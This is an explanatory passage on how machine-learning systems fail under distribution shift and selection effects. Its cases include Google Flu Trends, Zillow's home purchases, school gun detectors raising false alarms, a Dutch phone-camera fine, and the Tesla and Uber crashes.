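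The same model did much worse on the newer payments, but these results do not show how much of the decline was due to the pandemic. Criminals keep changing their methods to avoid detection, and the test data cover two full years, so some of the decline might have happened without it. The researchers had also merged two separate datasets, one for each period, so differences in how the bank prepared the records could have contributed.

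### The Bank of England's survey

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. The Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports that about 35% of them, or about nine banks, said their models performed worse. The figure covers 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks operating in the UK, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. The Bank left out answers from six insurers because they were too few to represent their industry.

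Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, suggest that rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers pause or reduce payments) forced banks to recalibrate their models. Forbearance can break the link between a borrower's finances and the records a model learns from. A borrower who loses a job would normally start to miss payments, but a payment holiday keeps the missed payments off the record. Bholat and colleagues note that traditional models needed recalibration as well as machine learning ones.

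The survey is good evidence that problems were common but weak evidence of how serious they were, because banks judged their own models and could describe the effect only as small or large. The other 65% did not necessarily have more robust models, since a bank might not have noticed a decline or might have used machine learning only for tasks that the pandemic did not affect. None of the banks said the pandemic had made machine learning less important to them, and half said it had become more important.

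### Google Flu Trends

The pandemic cases were easy to notice because so much changed at once, but the errors in Google Flu Trends built up less visibly over several years. Google launched the system in 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but its figures were one to two weeks old when they appeared, while search data was available almost immediately.

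Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They started with the 50 million most common searches and tested how well each one, on its own, tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions. They then combined the best ones and settled on 45, because adding more did not improve the predictions. If q is the share of all searches that match one of the 45, and p is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, the model is

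log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × log(q / (1 − q))

where training sets b₀ and b₁. On weeks that the researchers had held out, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

The first clear failure came in 2009, when the program underestimated the spring wave of a new strain, H1N1. Google revised the model that autumn. Later its estimates were too high, and at one point in the winter of 2012–13 they were more than double the CDC's figure. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the model had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They also compared it with a simple forecast based on the CDC's earlier figures. The average error was 0.49 percentage points for Google's estimates and 0.31 for the simple forecast. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained useful information, but Google's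 model was using it badly.

Google attributed Flu Trends' overestimates in the 2012–13 season to alarming news coverage, which could have led healthy people to search for flu symptoms. Searches would then have risen without any change in the level of illness. This may explain much of the error that winter, but Lazer and colleagues objected that it does not explain why the estimates had been too high for most of the previous year and a half, including a season with less coverage.

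Lazer and colleagues put more weight on changes to the search engine. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough or fever. Both could prompt further searches about flu. If b₁ were 1 and these prompts raised q by 30% with no change in the amount of illness, the estimate would also rise by about 30%. The timing fits a run of overestimates beginning in August 2011, but the explanation is an inference because the researchers did not have the search logs needed to measure the effect.

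The third explanation is overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data. With 50 million searches to choose from, some were bound to match the flu figures by accident. The developers had to guard against searches about high school basketball, which is played in winter. The number of searches is only part of the problem. The model had 1,152 weekly figures to fit, 128 for each of the nine regions. If these had been independent, the best of 50 million random series would have had a correlation of only about 0.16 with them. But flu rises and falls at about the same time each year in all nine regions, and the training data covered only about four winters. Any search that peaks in winter will look like a good predictor, so the model was, as Lazer and colleagues put it, part flu detector and part winter detector.

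Overfitting explains the 2009 failure well, because H1N1 arrived in spring, when winter searches were falling. It is less convincing as the only cause of errors that began two years after Google revised the model. The causes could also have reinforced each other, since a search only accidentally connected to flu can change for reasons unrelated to it. Google revised the model again in 2013 to reduce the effect of sudden media interest, and stopped publishing estimates in 2015. Regularly refitting the model to the latest CDC figures would have corrected a steady overestimate, whatever its cause.

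### Zillow's home purchases

In the flu case, the estimates probably had little influence on what people searched for. At Zillow, a US property website, a model's output was an offer to buy a home, and the company acquired only the homes whose owners accepted. Zillow Offers, which started in 2018, bought homes directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them, usually within months.

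To price a home, Zillow estimated its current value and what it would sell for after repairs. It based these estimates on learned models, information from the owner, an inspection and a review by its staff. It then allowed for repairs, selling costs and a service fee. In February 2021 it announced that for eligible homes in some markets, the Zestimate, the automated valuation on its website, would serve as its initial cash offer.

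On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business. Zillow reported in its filings that in the third quarter it had bought 9,680 homes, sold 3,032, and written down the value of its unsold homes by $304 million because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down was equivalent to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes in the fourth quarter and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far more unpredictable than the company had anticipated.

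### Why unbiased estimates can lead to overpayment

A buyer can lose money this way even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose that many homes are each worth $300,000 and a model's estimates are either $20,000 too high or $20,000 too low, with equal chance. The buyer offers what the model estimates. Half the owners receive an offer of $320,000 and half receive $280,000. If owners know what their homes are worth, they accept the high offers and refuse the low ones. The average error over all the homes is

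½ × $20,000 + ½ × (−$20,000) = 0

but the average error over the homes that the buyer gets is $20,000.

Testing the model on past sales would not reveal this, because those sales include the homes it undervalues. Some of the homes that the model values at $320,000 are worth $300,000 and others $340,000, but only the owners of the $300,000 homes accept the offer. The correct valuation for the same input is therefore lower among the homes bought than among homes in general, which is a form of concept shift. Owners can also know things that are missing from the data, such as a noisy neighbour or a damp basement.

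In practice, errors vary in size. The next table shows what happens if the buyer raises or lowers every offer by a fixed amount, assuming the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000.

| Change to every offer | Owners who accept | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Raise by $10,000 | 69% | $20,000 |
| None | 50% | $16,000 |
| Cut by $16,000 | 21% | $11,000 |
| Cut by $27,000 | 9% | $9,000 |

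Lower offers reduce the loss on each home but never remove it, because owners still accept only if the model has overvalued their homes by more than the cut.

Real owners are less exacting, because some do not know what their home would sell for and others will take less for a quick and certain sale. If every owner in the first example would accept $20,000 below the home's value, all of them would sell, and the buyer's average error would be zero. A company like Zillow depends on such owners. The selection effect grows as more owners compare the offer with what they could get elsewhere.

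### What went wrong at Zillow

Selection alone does not explain the timing. It must have affected Zillow's purchases from the start, yet earlier in 2021 the company had been selling homes for more than it forecast, because prices were rising so fast. US home prices were still rising that autumn, but more slowly, so a forecast that extended the earlier growth would have been too high. If a company pays $300,000 for a home and expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month, it will forecast a resale price of about $318,000 after four months. If prices rise by only 0.5% a month, the home will sell for about $306,000, which is $12,000 less than forecast.

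Managers' decisions may have made the losses much worse. Parker and Putzier reported in the Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (2021) that Zillow wanted to catch up with its rival Opendoor and raised its offers to win more homes. As the first row of the table shows, Zillow would likely have bought more homes and overpaid by more on each, just as price growth slowed. Opendoor used pricing models in the same market and stayed in business, which suggests that the cooling market alone was not enough to force a closure.

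Zillow's own account suggests that its forecasts failed when the market changed. The role of selection is conjecture, because nobody has published the offers that owners refused. With those offers, an analyst could check whether the refused homes later sold for more than Zillow's estimates and whether Zillow had already overpaid for the accepted ones on the day of purchase, as the selection effect predicts. A slowing market would instead produce errors that grew with the time between purchase and resale.

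### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem a name in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if making it changes the data it is meant to predict. Instead of a fixed distribution Q, they use a distribution that depends on the model in use, which can be written Q(f). The quantity that matters is then the performative risk:

PR(f) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) when (x, y) is a random draw from Q(f)

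The model f appears twice because it determines both the predictions and the cases to which they will be applied. A held-out test on data from before deployment may therefore estimate PR(f) poorly. Fraud detection is performative because criminals change their methods once a bank blocks the old ones. At Zillow, Q(f) would be the distribution of homes whose owners accept the offers that f produces.

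Retraining on the new data is a natural response, but the new model changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is already the best one for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. A different model might still perform better than the stable one, because it might produce data that are easier to predict.

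The lower three rows of the table show retraining that never settles. With unadjusted offers, the buyer overpays by an average of $16,000, so it cuts every offer by that amount. It then buys fewer homes and overpays by $11,000, so it cuts offers again, bringing the total cut to $27,000, and still overpays by $9,000. Each correction is right for the homes already bought, but it changes which owners accept the next offer. Here the data respond slightly too strongly for the proof to apply, and the buyer keeps cutting its offers until almost nobody sells to it.

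## Harmless objects mistaken for guns, phones and footballs

A program that looks for guns or phones in camera pictures can fail even if nothing has changed since its training, because no training set includes every harmless thing people carry or every way they hold their hands. In October 2025, one such program in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a teenager's bag of crisps as a possible gun, and armed police handcuffed him.

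### Training a detector on what to ignore

An object detector searches a picture for certain kinds of object and marks where they are. To train one to find guns, engineers collect pictures and draw a box around every gun. Everything outside the boxes, and every picture without a gun, is an example of what to ignore. The detector gives each region of a picture a score s between 0 and 1, and the loss for that region is

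−log(s) if it contains a gun, and −log(1 − s) if it does not

Training therefore raises the scores of guns and lowers those of everything else. In use, the software issues an alert if a score reaches a threshold.

A gun detector can easily reject most parts of an image that contain no gun, since a wall looks nothing like a pistol. To teach it the harder cases, engineers often run a partly trained detector on gun-free pictures, collect whatever it wrongly flags, and train it further on those examples. This reduces false alarms on umbrellas and power drills if the pictures include them, but not on objects missing from the pictures.

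The Good–Turing estimate, a rule from statistics, can show roughly how often a system will meet something missing from its training set. The chance that a new random example is of a kind not in the set is about equal to the share of the set's examples whose kind appears only once. If a training set has a million random views of everyday scenes, and 1,000 of them show something that appears nowhere else in the set, about one new view in 1,000 will show something the set lacks. A network of 1,000 cameras, each checked once a second, would produce about one such view every second. Most will not resemble a gun, but a few may.

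Each unfamiliar object is an out-of-distribution input. If the mix of harmless objects in use differs from the mix in training, that is covariate shift, because the correct label for each object, such as "not a gun" for a bag of crisps, stays the same.

### Nine false alarms a day

A detector can be extremely accurate on each frame and still raise false alarms every day. Suppose that it wrongly flags one frame in ten million and checks one frame a second from each of 1,000 cameras. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the expected number of false alarms is

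1,000 × 86,400 / 10,000,000 = 8.64

or about nine a day. With 7,000 cameras it would be about 60. Nearly all alarms will be false if real guns are very rare, just as most positive results are false when a screening program looks for a rare disease.

A bag that looks like a gun in one frame will probably look much the same a second later, so requiring two flagged frames in a row may still let many false alarms through. With this rule, 1,000 cameras would raise a false alarm about once in 3,000 years if errors in successive frames were independent. Because the same object can be flagged repeatedly, nine flagged frames may come from only two or three objects.

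This also makes the error rate hard to test. If a detector makes no mistakes on n independent gun-free frames, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of one in ten million would take 30 million such frames. A network of 1,000 cameras records that many in just over eight hours, but they would show the same corridors and bags over and over. A perfect result would be weak evidence of how the detector would perform at another school or another season.

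### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's school district uses Gun Detect, a program from the Virginia company Omnilert that analyses footage from existing security cameras. The district introduced the program in 2023 and had connected more than 7,000 cameras by spring 2024. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's staff review alerts that reach a set threshold before passing them to a school.

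On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, waiting for a ride home after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), except the dispatch time, which comes from a later lawsuit reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

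| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends out an alert that its staff have approved |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the original alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local police precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

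According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars came, and officers, several with guns drawn, made the four boys kneel, handcuffed them and searched them (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). They found no weapon. The officers had not seen the cancellation, which had been issued more than ten minutes earlier.

Omnilert and the district said the technology had worked as intended. A company spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it had made it look like a gun. He added that it still looked like one to most people even when they knew it was not. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy.

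The company's defence is reasonable for the software, which it built to flag anything that could be a firearm and leave the decision to people. It is less convincing for the service as a whole, because the district budgeted $560,000 a year for Omnilert's staff to monitor alerts, and those staff approved an image that the district's own reviewers rejected within two minutes.

### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

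Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published its findings in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner reported that 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told them that she noticed the cancellation only after police cleared the school grounds.

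The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode the cancellation and that the responding officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026, and the court has not yet ruled on their allegations. Omnilert responded that what happened to the students should not have happened and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

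On either account, the district's reviewers corrected the software's mistake, but the officers acted on it without having received the correction. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations. It said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove this.

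Neighbouring Charles County uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who heads that team, told the Banner that the district had seen no false positives. He evidently did not count toy weapons, because he described contacting the parents of students who had been playing with them. His district is also much smaller, so the comparison does not show that the software makes fewer mistakes there. But its procedure would have removed the step that failed at Kenwood, where the principal received the alert and forwarded it to the police.

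### What the detector responded to

Investigators concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, not just the bag. His hand was near his hip or pocket and held an item that extended slightly beyond his fingers. The system may have used a shortcut, because if people in the training pictures hold guns in a similar way, the hand's position helps predict a gun even when the object is only a few pixels wide.

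Testing this idea would require the training data, and Omnilert has published little about them. In a press release, Omnilert (2026) describes them as "carefully curated real-world imagery" and says it does not rely mainly on synthetic pictures. This description leaves out how many pictures show people holding snacks and whether any come from school cameras in the evening. The link to distribution shift is therefore conjecture. A detector trained on thousands of pictures of crisp packets might still have flagged this one, since Omnilert's reviewers also thought it looked like a gun. But the district's reviewers quickly recognised the mistake from the image and a short video, so a better detector could probably have done the same with that footage.

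According to the lawsuit, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. A score fitted to a training set with many guns will be far too high in schools where almost nobody has one, so this rating does not mean that nine in ten such alerts are correct.

Allen's family suspects that the software is more likely to flag Black people. The inspector general found no bias and noted that the program considers objects, not race. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because face recognition programs can have unequal error rates even when race is not an input. A proper test would compare false alarms per hour of footage for people of different skin colours carrying similar objects.

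### False alarms in other schools

The lawsuit claims that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false, but Matthews explains why the inspector general's figures do not quite support this. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that it passed to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police, but some of the others concerned replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so they were not all mistakes. For every 10,000 objects flagged, the district would have received about 400 alerts and needed to call the police for fewer than four.

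Engel put the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day. If he meant alerts that reached the district, and Omnilert's staff let through 4% of what the software flagged, the software was flagging about 300 objects a day. At one frame a second from 7,000 cameras, that is about one frame in two million. The rate could be much lower, because Omnilert advertises a version that can analyse up to 30 frames a second. Analysing more frames makes the software more likely to spot a gun that is visible only briefly, but also gives it more chances to make a mistake.

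Human reviewers also failed at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, which went into lockdown after software from ZeroEyes flagged a clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes analysts check each detection before the company contacts a school or the police, but as Jacobs points out in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, this check apparently did not work. The developers had trained the software on images of more than 100 types of firearm, but false alarms depend more on the variety of everything else in the training data. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about pretending to have a weapon, so the way the student held the clarinet may have mattered, as it did with Allen's hand.

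Entrance scanners can raise far more alarms, but each one does less harm. Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, uses scanners from the company Evolv in 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert, which works out at 4,200 alerts, or about 156 per school. Nearly all are for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. Staff can check a bag at the door, so an error usually causes only a short delay. But staff who see about 156 alerts every morning, nearly all of them harmless, may stop looking carefully.

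Companies accept false alarms because missing a real gun could be much worse. Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl. The company told Undark that the gunman had not shown his weapon within view of the cameras running the program (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). If so, a lower detection threshold would have caused more false alarms without detecting this gun.

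### A Dutch driver's empty hand

Dutch police use roadside cameras to catch drivers holding phones. One of them, MONOcam, is a camera on a tripod with software that the police developed themselves, according to ROADPOL's *Dutch Police Throw In MONOcam*. The software finds a car's number plate, locates the matching windscreen, and searches the driver's side for hands, mobile devices and phone holders, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The police only have to show that the driver was holding a phone, not what the driver was using it for.

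In November 2023, Tim Hansen received a €380 fine for using his phone at the wheel a month earlier. He did not remember doing so and looked up the photograph. At first glance he appears to be making a call, but his hand is empty, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. He said he had been scratching his head. Hansen, who works on software that analyses images, called the error a false positive and said that "100% correct prediction is rare" in a blog post quoted in Boing Boing's *man fined for scratching his head* (2024). In a similar case, another Dutch driver said the camera's photograph showed an ice pack in her hand and her phone in a holder in front of her, according to PhoneArena's *Phone camera confusion leads to a hefty fine for this driver*.

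According to the algorithm register, the police used video recordings to develop MONOcam and deleted them afterwards. Deleting them protects the privacy of the people filmed but makes it hard to check how many were touching their heads. A student thesis on the same policing task, *Driver Handheld Cell Phone Usage Detection*, used 2,038 images of drivers with and without phones. If one driver in 500 is scratching their head when photographed, a random set of that size would contain about four examples. Nothing links the thesis to MONOcam, and it is conjecture that a shortage of such pictures led to Hansen's fine. As at Kenwood, the system may have used the position of the hand as a shortcut, because most drivers with a hand beside one ear in the training pictures may have been on the phone.

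If an officer looked at Hansen's photograph before the police issued the fine, that check failed too, even though it was much less urgent than checking an alert about a gun. Hansen had to find the mistake himself. Even a low error rate could affect many drivers. *Many more are caught using phone in traffic thanks to camera* (DutchNews.nl, 2026) attributes about 73,000 fines in 2025 to a newer type of camera. If one in 1,000 were wrong, about 73 drivers would have been fined wrongly. The true share is hard to measure because some drivers pay without checking the photograph and some who object were holding a phone.

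### The linesman's head

In 2020 the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a match with an automated camera that was supposed to follow the ball but repeatedly followed a linesman's bald head instead. Little is publicly known about the camera's training data. The data may have included too few bald linesmen, but a smooth, pale, round head can also look like a ball in a small or blurred image, no matter how varied the training data are.

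This kind of error is more likely in ball tracking than in gun detection, because a gun detector can raise no alert if every score is low, but a camera always has to point somewhere. If the camera follows the region with the highest score, it will turn to the next best candidate whenever players hide the ball. Viewers missed parts of the match because there was no human operator, who could have turned the camera back within seconds.

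## Crashes in road scenes the system was not prepared for

A false alarm in a driving system can make a car brake hard for no reason with traffic close behind it. Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). To limit needless braking, designers write rules that keep the car from braking until a hazard looks real. When a car fails to brake for a real hazard, the cause may be a gap in its training, a rule that rests on a false assumption, or both.

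### From sensors to brakes

A driving system passes information through a chain of stages. These are usually divided as follows, though some newer systems use one learned model for most of the chain.

| Stage | Task | Usually learned or written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Measure light, distance and speed with cameras, radar and lidar (which times reflected laser pulses) | Hand-written |
| Detection | Find objects in the measurements | Learned |
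| Classification | Label each object, for example as a vehicle or pedestrian | Learned |
| Tracking | Link an object's positions over time | Mostly hand-written |
| Prediction | Estimate where each object will go | Either or both |
| Planning | Choose a path and speed | Mostly hand-written |
| Braking and steering | Carry out the plan within set limits | Hand-written |

More training examples may help a learned stage that failed because nothing in its training data resembled the scene. They will not help a hand-written stage that works as designed but relies on a false assumption about the road.

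Designers also make an assumption about where people will use the system. Its *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather and other conditions it is meant to work in. A system built for motorways, for instance, may not be designed to handle traffic that crosses its path.

### A lorry across the road in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and adjusted its speed to the traffic ahead, but the driver was still responsible for watching the road. A lorry coming the other way turned left across the car's path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath it. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed the driver.

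NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the car's approach from its stored data. The driver's last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. For the final 1 minute 35 seconds, the cruise control detected no vehicle ahead. The car came over a crest 1,132 feet from the point of impact, which gave the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Nobody braked or steered away, and the car gave no collision warning.

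The weather was clear, the sun was high behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem, so this crash differs from camera failures in glare and fog. The car's data contain no sign that the system identified the lorry, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object, so the failure was at or near the detection stage. The images investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event, so they do not show the camera's view before the crash.

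### What Tesla's detector was built to recognise

The car's collision warning and automatic braking were designed to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. Autopilot's cruise control could also brake for an object it could not classify as a vehicle, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it.

Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real hazards. Suppose each sensor detects 90% of real obstacles and wrongly reports one in 1,000 harmless scenes, and their errors are independent. A system that requires agreement then raises a false alarm in one harmless scene in a million, but it detects only 81% of the obstacles. The data from the Williston crash are not enough to determine whether one sensor or both missed the trailer.

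The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tested a Tesla Model S and a comparable Mercedes on a track. The Tesla's automatic braking avoided a crash in most tests in which it approached another vehicle from behind. Neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path or turning left in front of it. NHTSA found no defect in the Tesla, because no company it contacted had designed its braking systems of that period to handle crossing traffic.

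These tests show that the Tesla's braking could fail when traffic ahead was crossing its path rather than moving in the same direction, but not whether a learned component was at fault. The training pictures may have included too few trailers seen from the side, which would make this a case of covariate shift, but that is conjecture. The engineers may instead have written a rule that ignored objects outside the situations the system was meant to handle. The NTSB attributed the failure to the design, concluding that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". It inferred this from the car's data and from how the system was meant to work.

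The design suited a road without crossing traffic. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was for highways and limited-access roads, which drivers enter and leave by ramps. Tesla did not make the software enforce this operational design domain. Highway 27A has junctions and private driveways, but the software treated it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed cruising speeds of up to 90 mph there.

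### The driver as the last safeguard

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the system detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times and followed it with a chime six times. The longest stretch between alerts without hands on the wheel was nearly six minutes.

The car judged the driver's attention by checking for a turning force on the steering wheel, which is a poor measure because a driver can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. The NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause. It said Autopilot's design also contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for so long and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. The car's data strongly support the inference that the Tesla driver was not paying attention, but investigators could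 not establish why.

### A pedestrian in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a point where the road was at least four lanes wide and had no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 mph, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

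The system had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, so the failure came later in the chain than at Williston. The car's log records how the classification and the predicted path changed:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
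| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. A classifier typically scores each possible label and reports the one with the highest score. If the scores for an object are 0.36 for vehicle, 0.34 for other and 0.30 for bicycle, a small change in the measurements can change the reported label. This need not be dangerous if the later stages can still track it as the same object, moving in the same direction.

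### The lost motion history

To predict where an object will go, a simple tracker estimates its velocity v from two positions, p₁ and p₂, measured k seconds apart:

v = (p₂ − p₁) / k

The predicted position h seconds later is then p₂ + v × h. Herzberg had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact. If she was walking at 4.5 feet per second, a normal walking pace, this formula would have placed her 17.6 feet farther across the road at impact. The left lane was 13.6 feet wide, so her predicted position would have been about 4 feet into the car's lane.

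Uber's system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. With only one position left, it could not calculate a velocity, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it therefore lost the earlier positions that showed she was crossing the road.

When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, a second rule still distorted the prediction. The system gave each classified object a likely goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other". The system therefore predicted that Herzberg would either stand still or travel alongside the car, when she was walking into its path.

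The system also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it could still predict such a pedestrian's path from their speed and direction if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The main report says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because it made no provision for jaywalking. The missing provision better explains why the system predicted the wrong path than why it misclassified her, since it could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks.

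The log shows that these rules produced wrong predictions. Herzberg was crossing the road throughout, but whenever the system changed its label for her, it usually predicted that she would stay still, and once the label persisted, it predicted that she would move along the lane. The log does not show whether better rules would have prevented the crash.

### Whether the training data were to blame

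The labels may instead have changed because Uber's training data included too few people pushing bicycles, especially seen from the side and at night. A person beside a bicycle could then be an out-of-distribution input, even if the data included plenty of pedestrians and cyclists. This is conjecture, because the NTSB did not compare the classifier's performance on such scenes and on others. Its report mentions machine learning only in general terms.

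Darkness could also have made classification harder. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, and the labels in the log came mainly from lidar. But a dark picture contains less information no matter how varied the training data are. The recording also makes the road look darker than it was. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

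Uber was familiar with people crossing in the middle of a block. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators, whom it trained to watch for jaywalkers, said they met them routinely. The system's failure to allow for such crossings therefore came from a wrong design assumption about a familiar event. More recordings of the route would not have fixed it unless someone had also changed the system's rules.

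### One second without braking

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then suppress emergency braking for one second, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It gave the operator no alert during that second. If the car could still avoid a collision after the pause, it would brake up to its limits. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to lessen the impact.

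The car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and the logged speeds put it about 22.3 metres from Herzberg. To stop in that distance it needed a deceleration of

v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², although the car could brake harder. The deceleration could also increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so reaching 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once within these limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. Uber later let the deceleration build up four times faster. With that change and no pause, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

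The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but Uber's system switched it off. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how reliable the system would have been.

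### An operator watching a phone

Uber relied on the operator to cover all these gaps. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up only one second before it.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. This inference is well supported, because investigators had video of her and measurements of the road and the car's brakes. Her distraction does not excuse the software's errors, because a safeguard that depends on constant human attention is weak. The NTSB cites research finding that people are very poor at monitoring automation and are less likely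 to notice a failure when failures are rare.

Uber had made such a lapse more likely to go unnoticed. In autumn 2017 it cut each car's crew from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Cameras faced the operators, but Uber seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that it had reviewed any of this operator's recordings before the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

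### A second impact in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. Luu, in notes on an investigation report that Cruise commissioned, writes that the robotaxi stopped and then moved off with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

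Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Koopman (2024) analyzes the crash using both reports. The public version of Exponent's report is redacted, so outsiders cannot fully check its findings.

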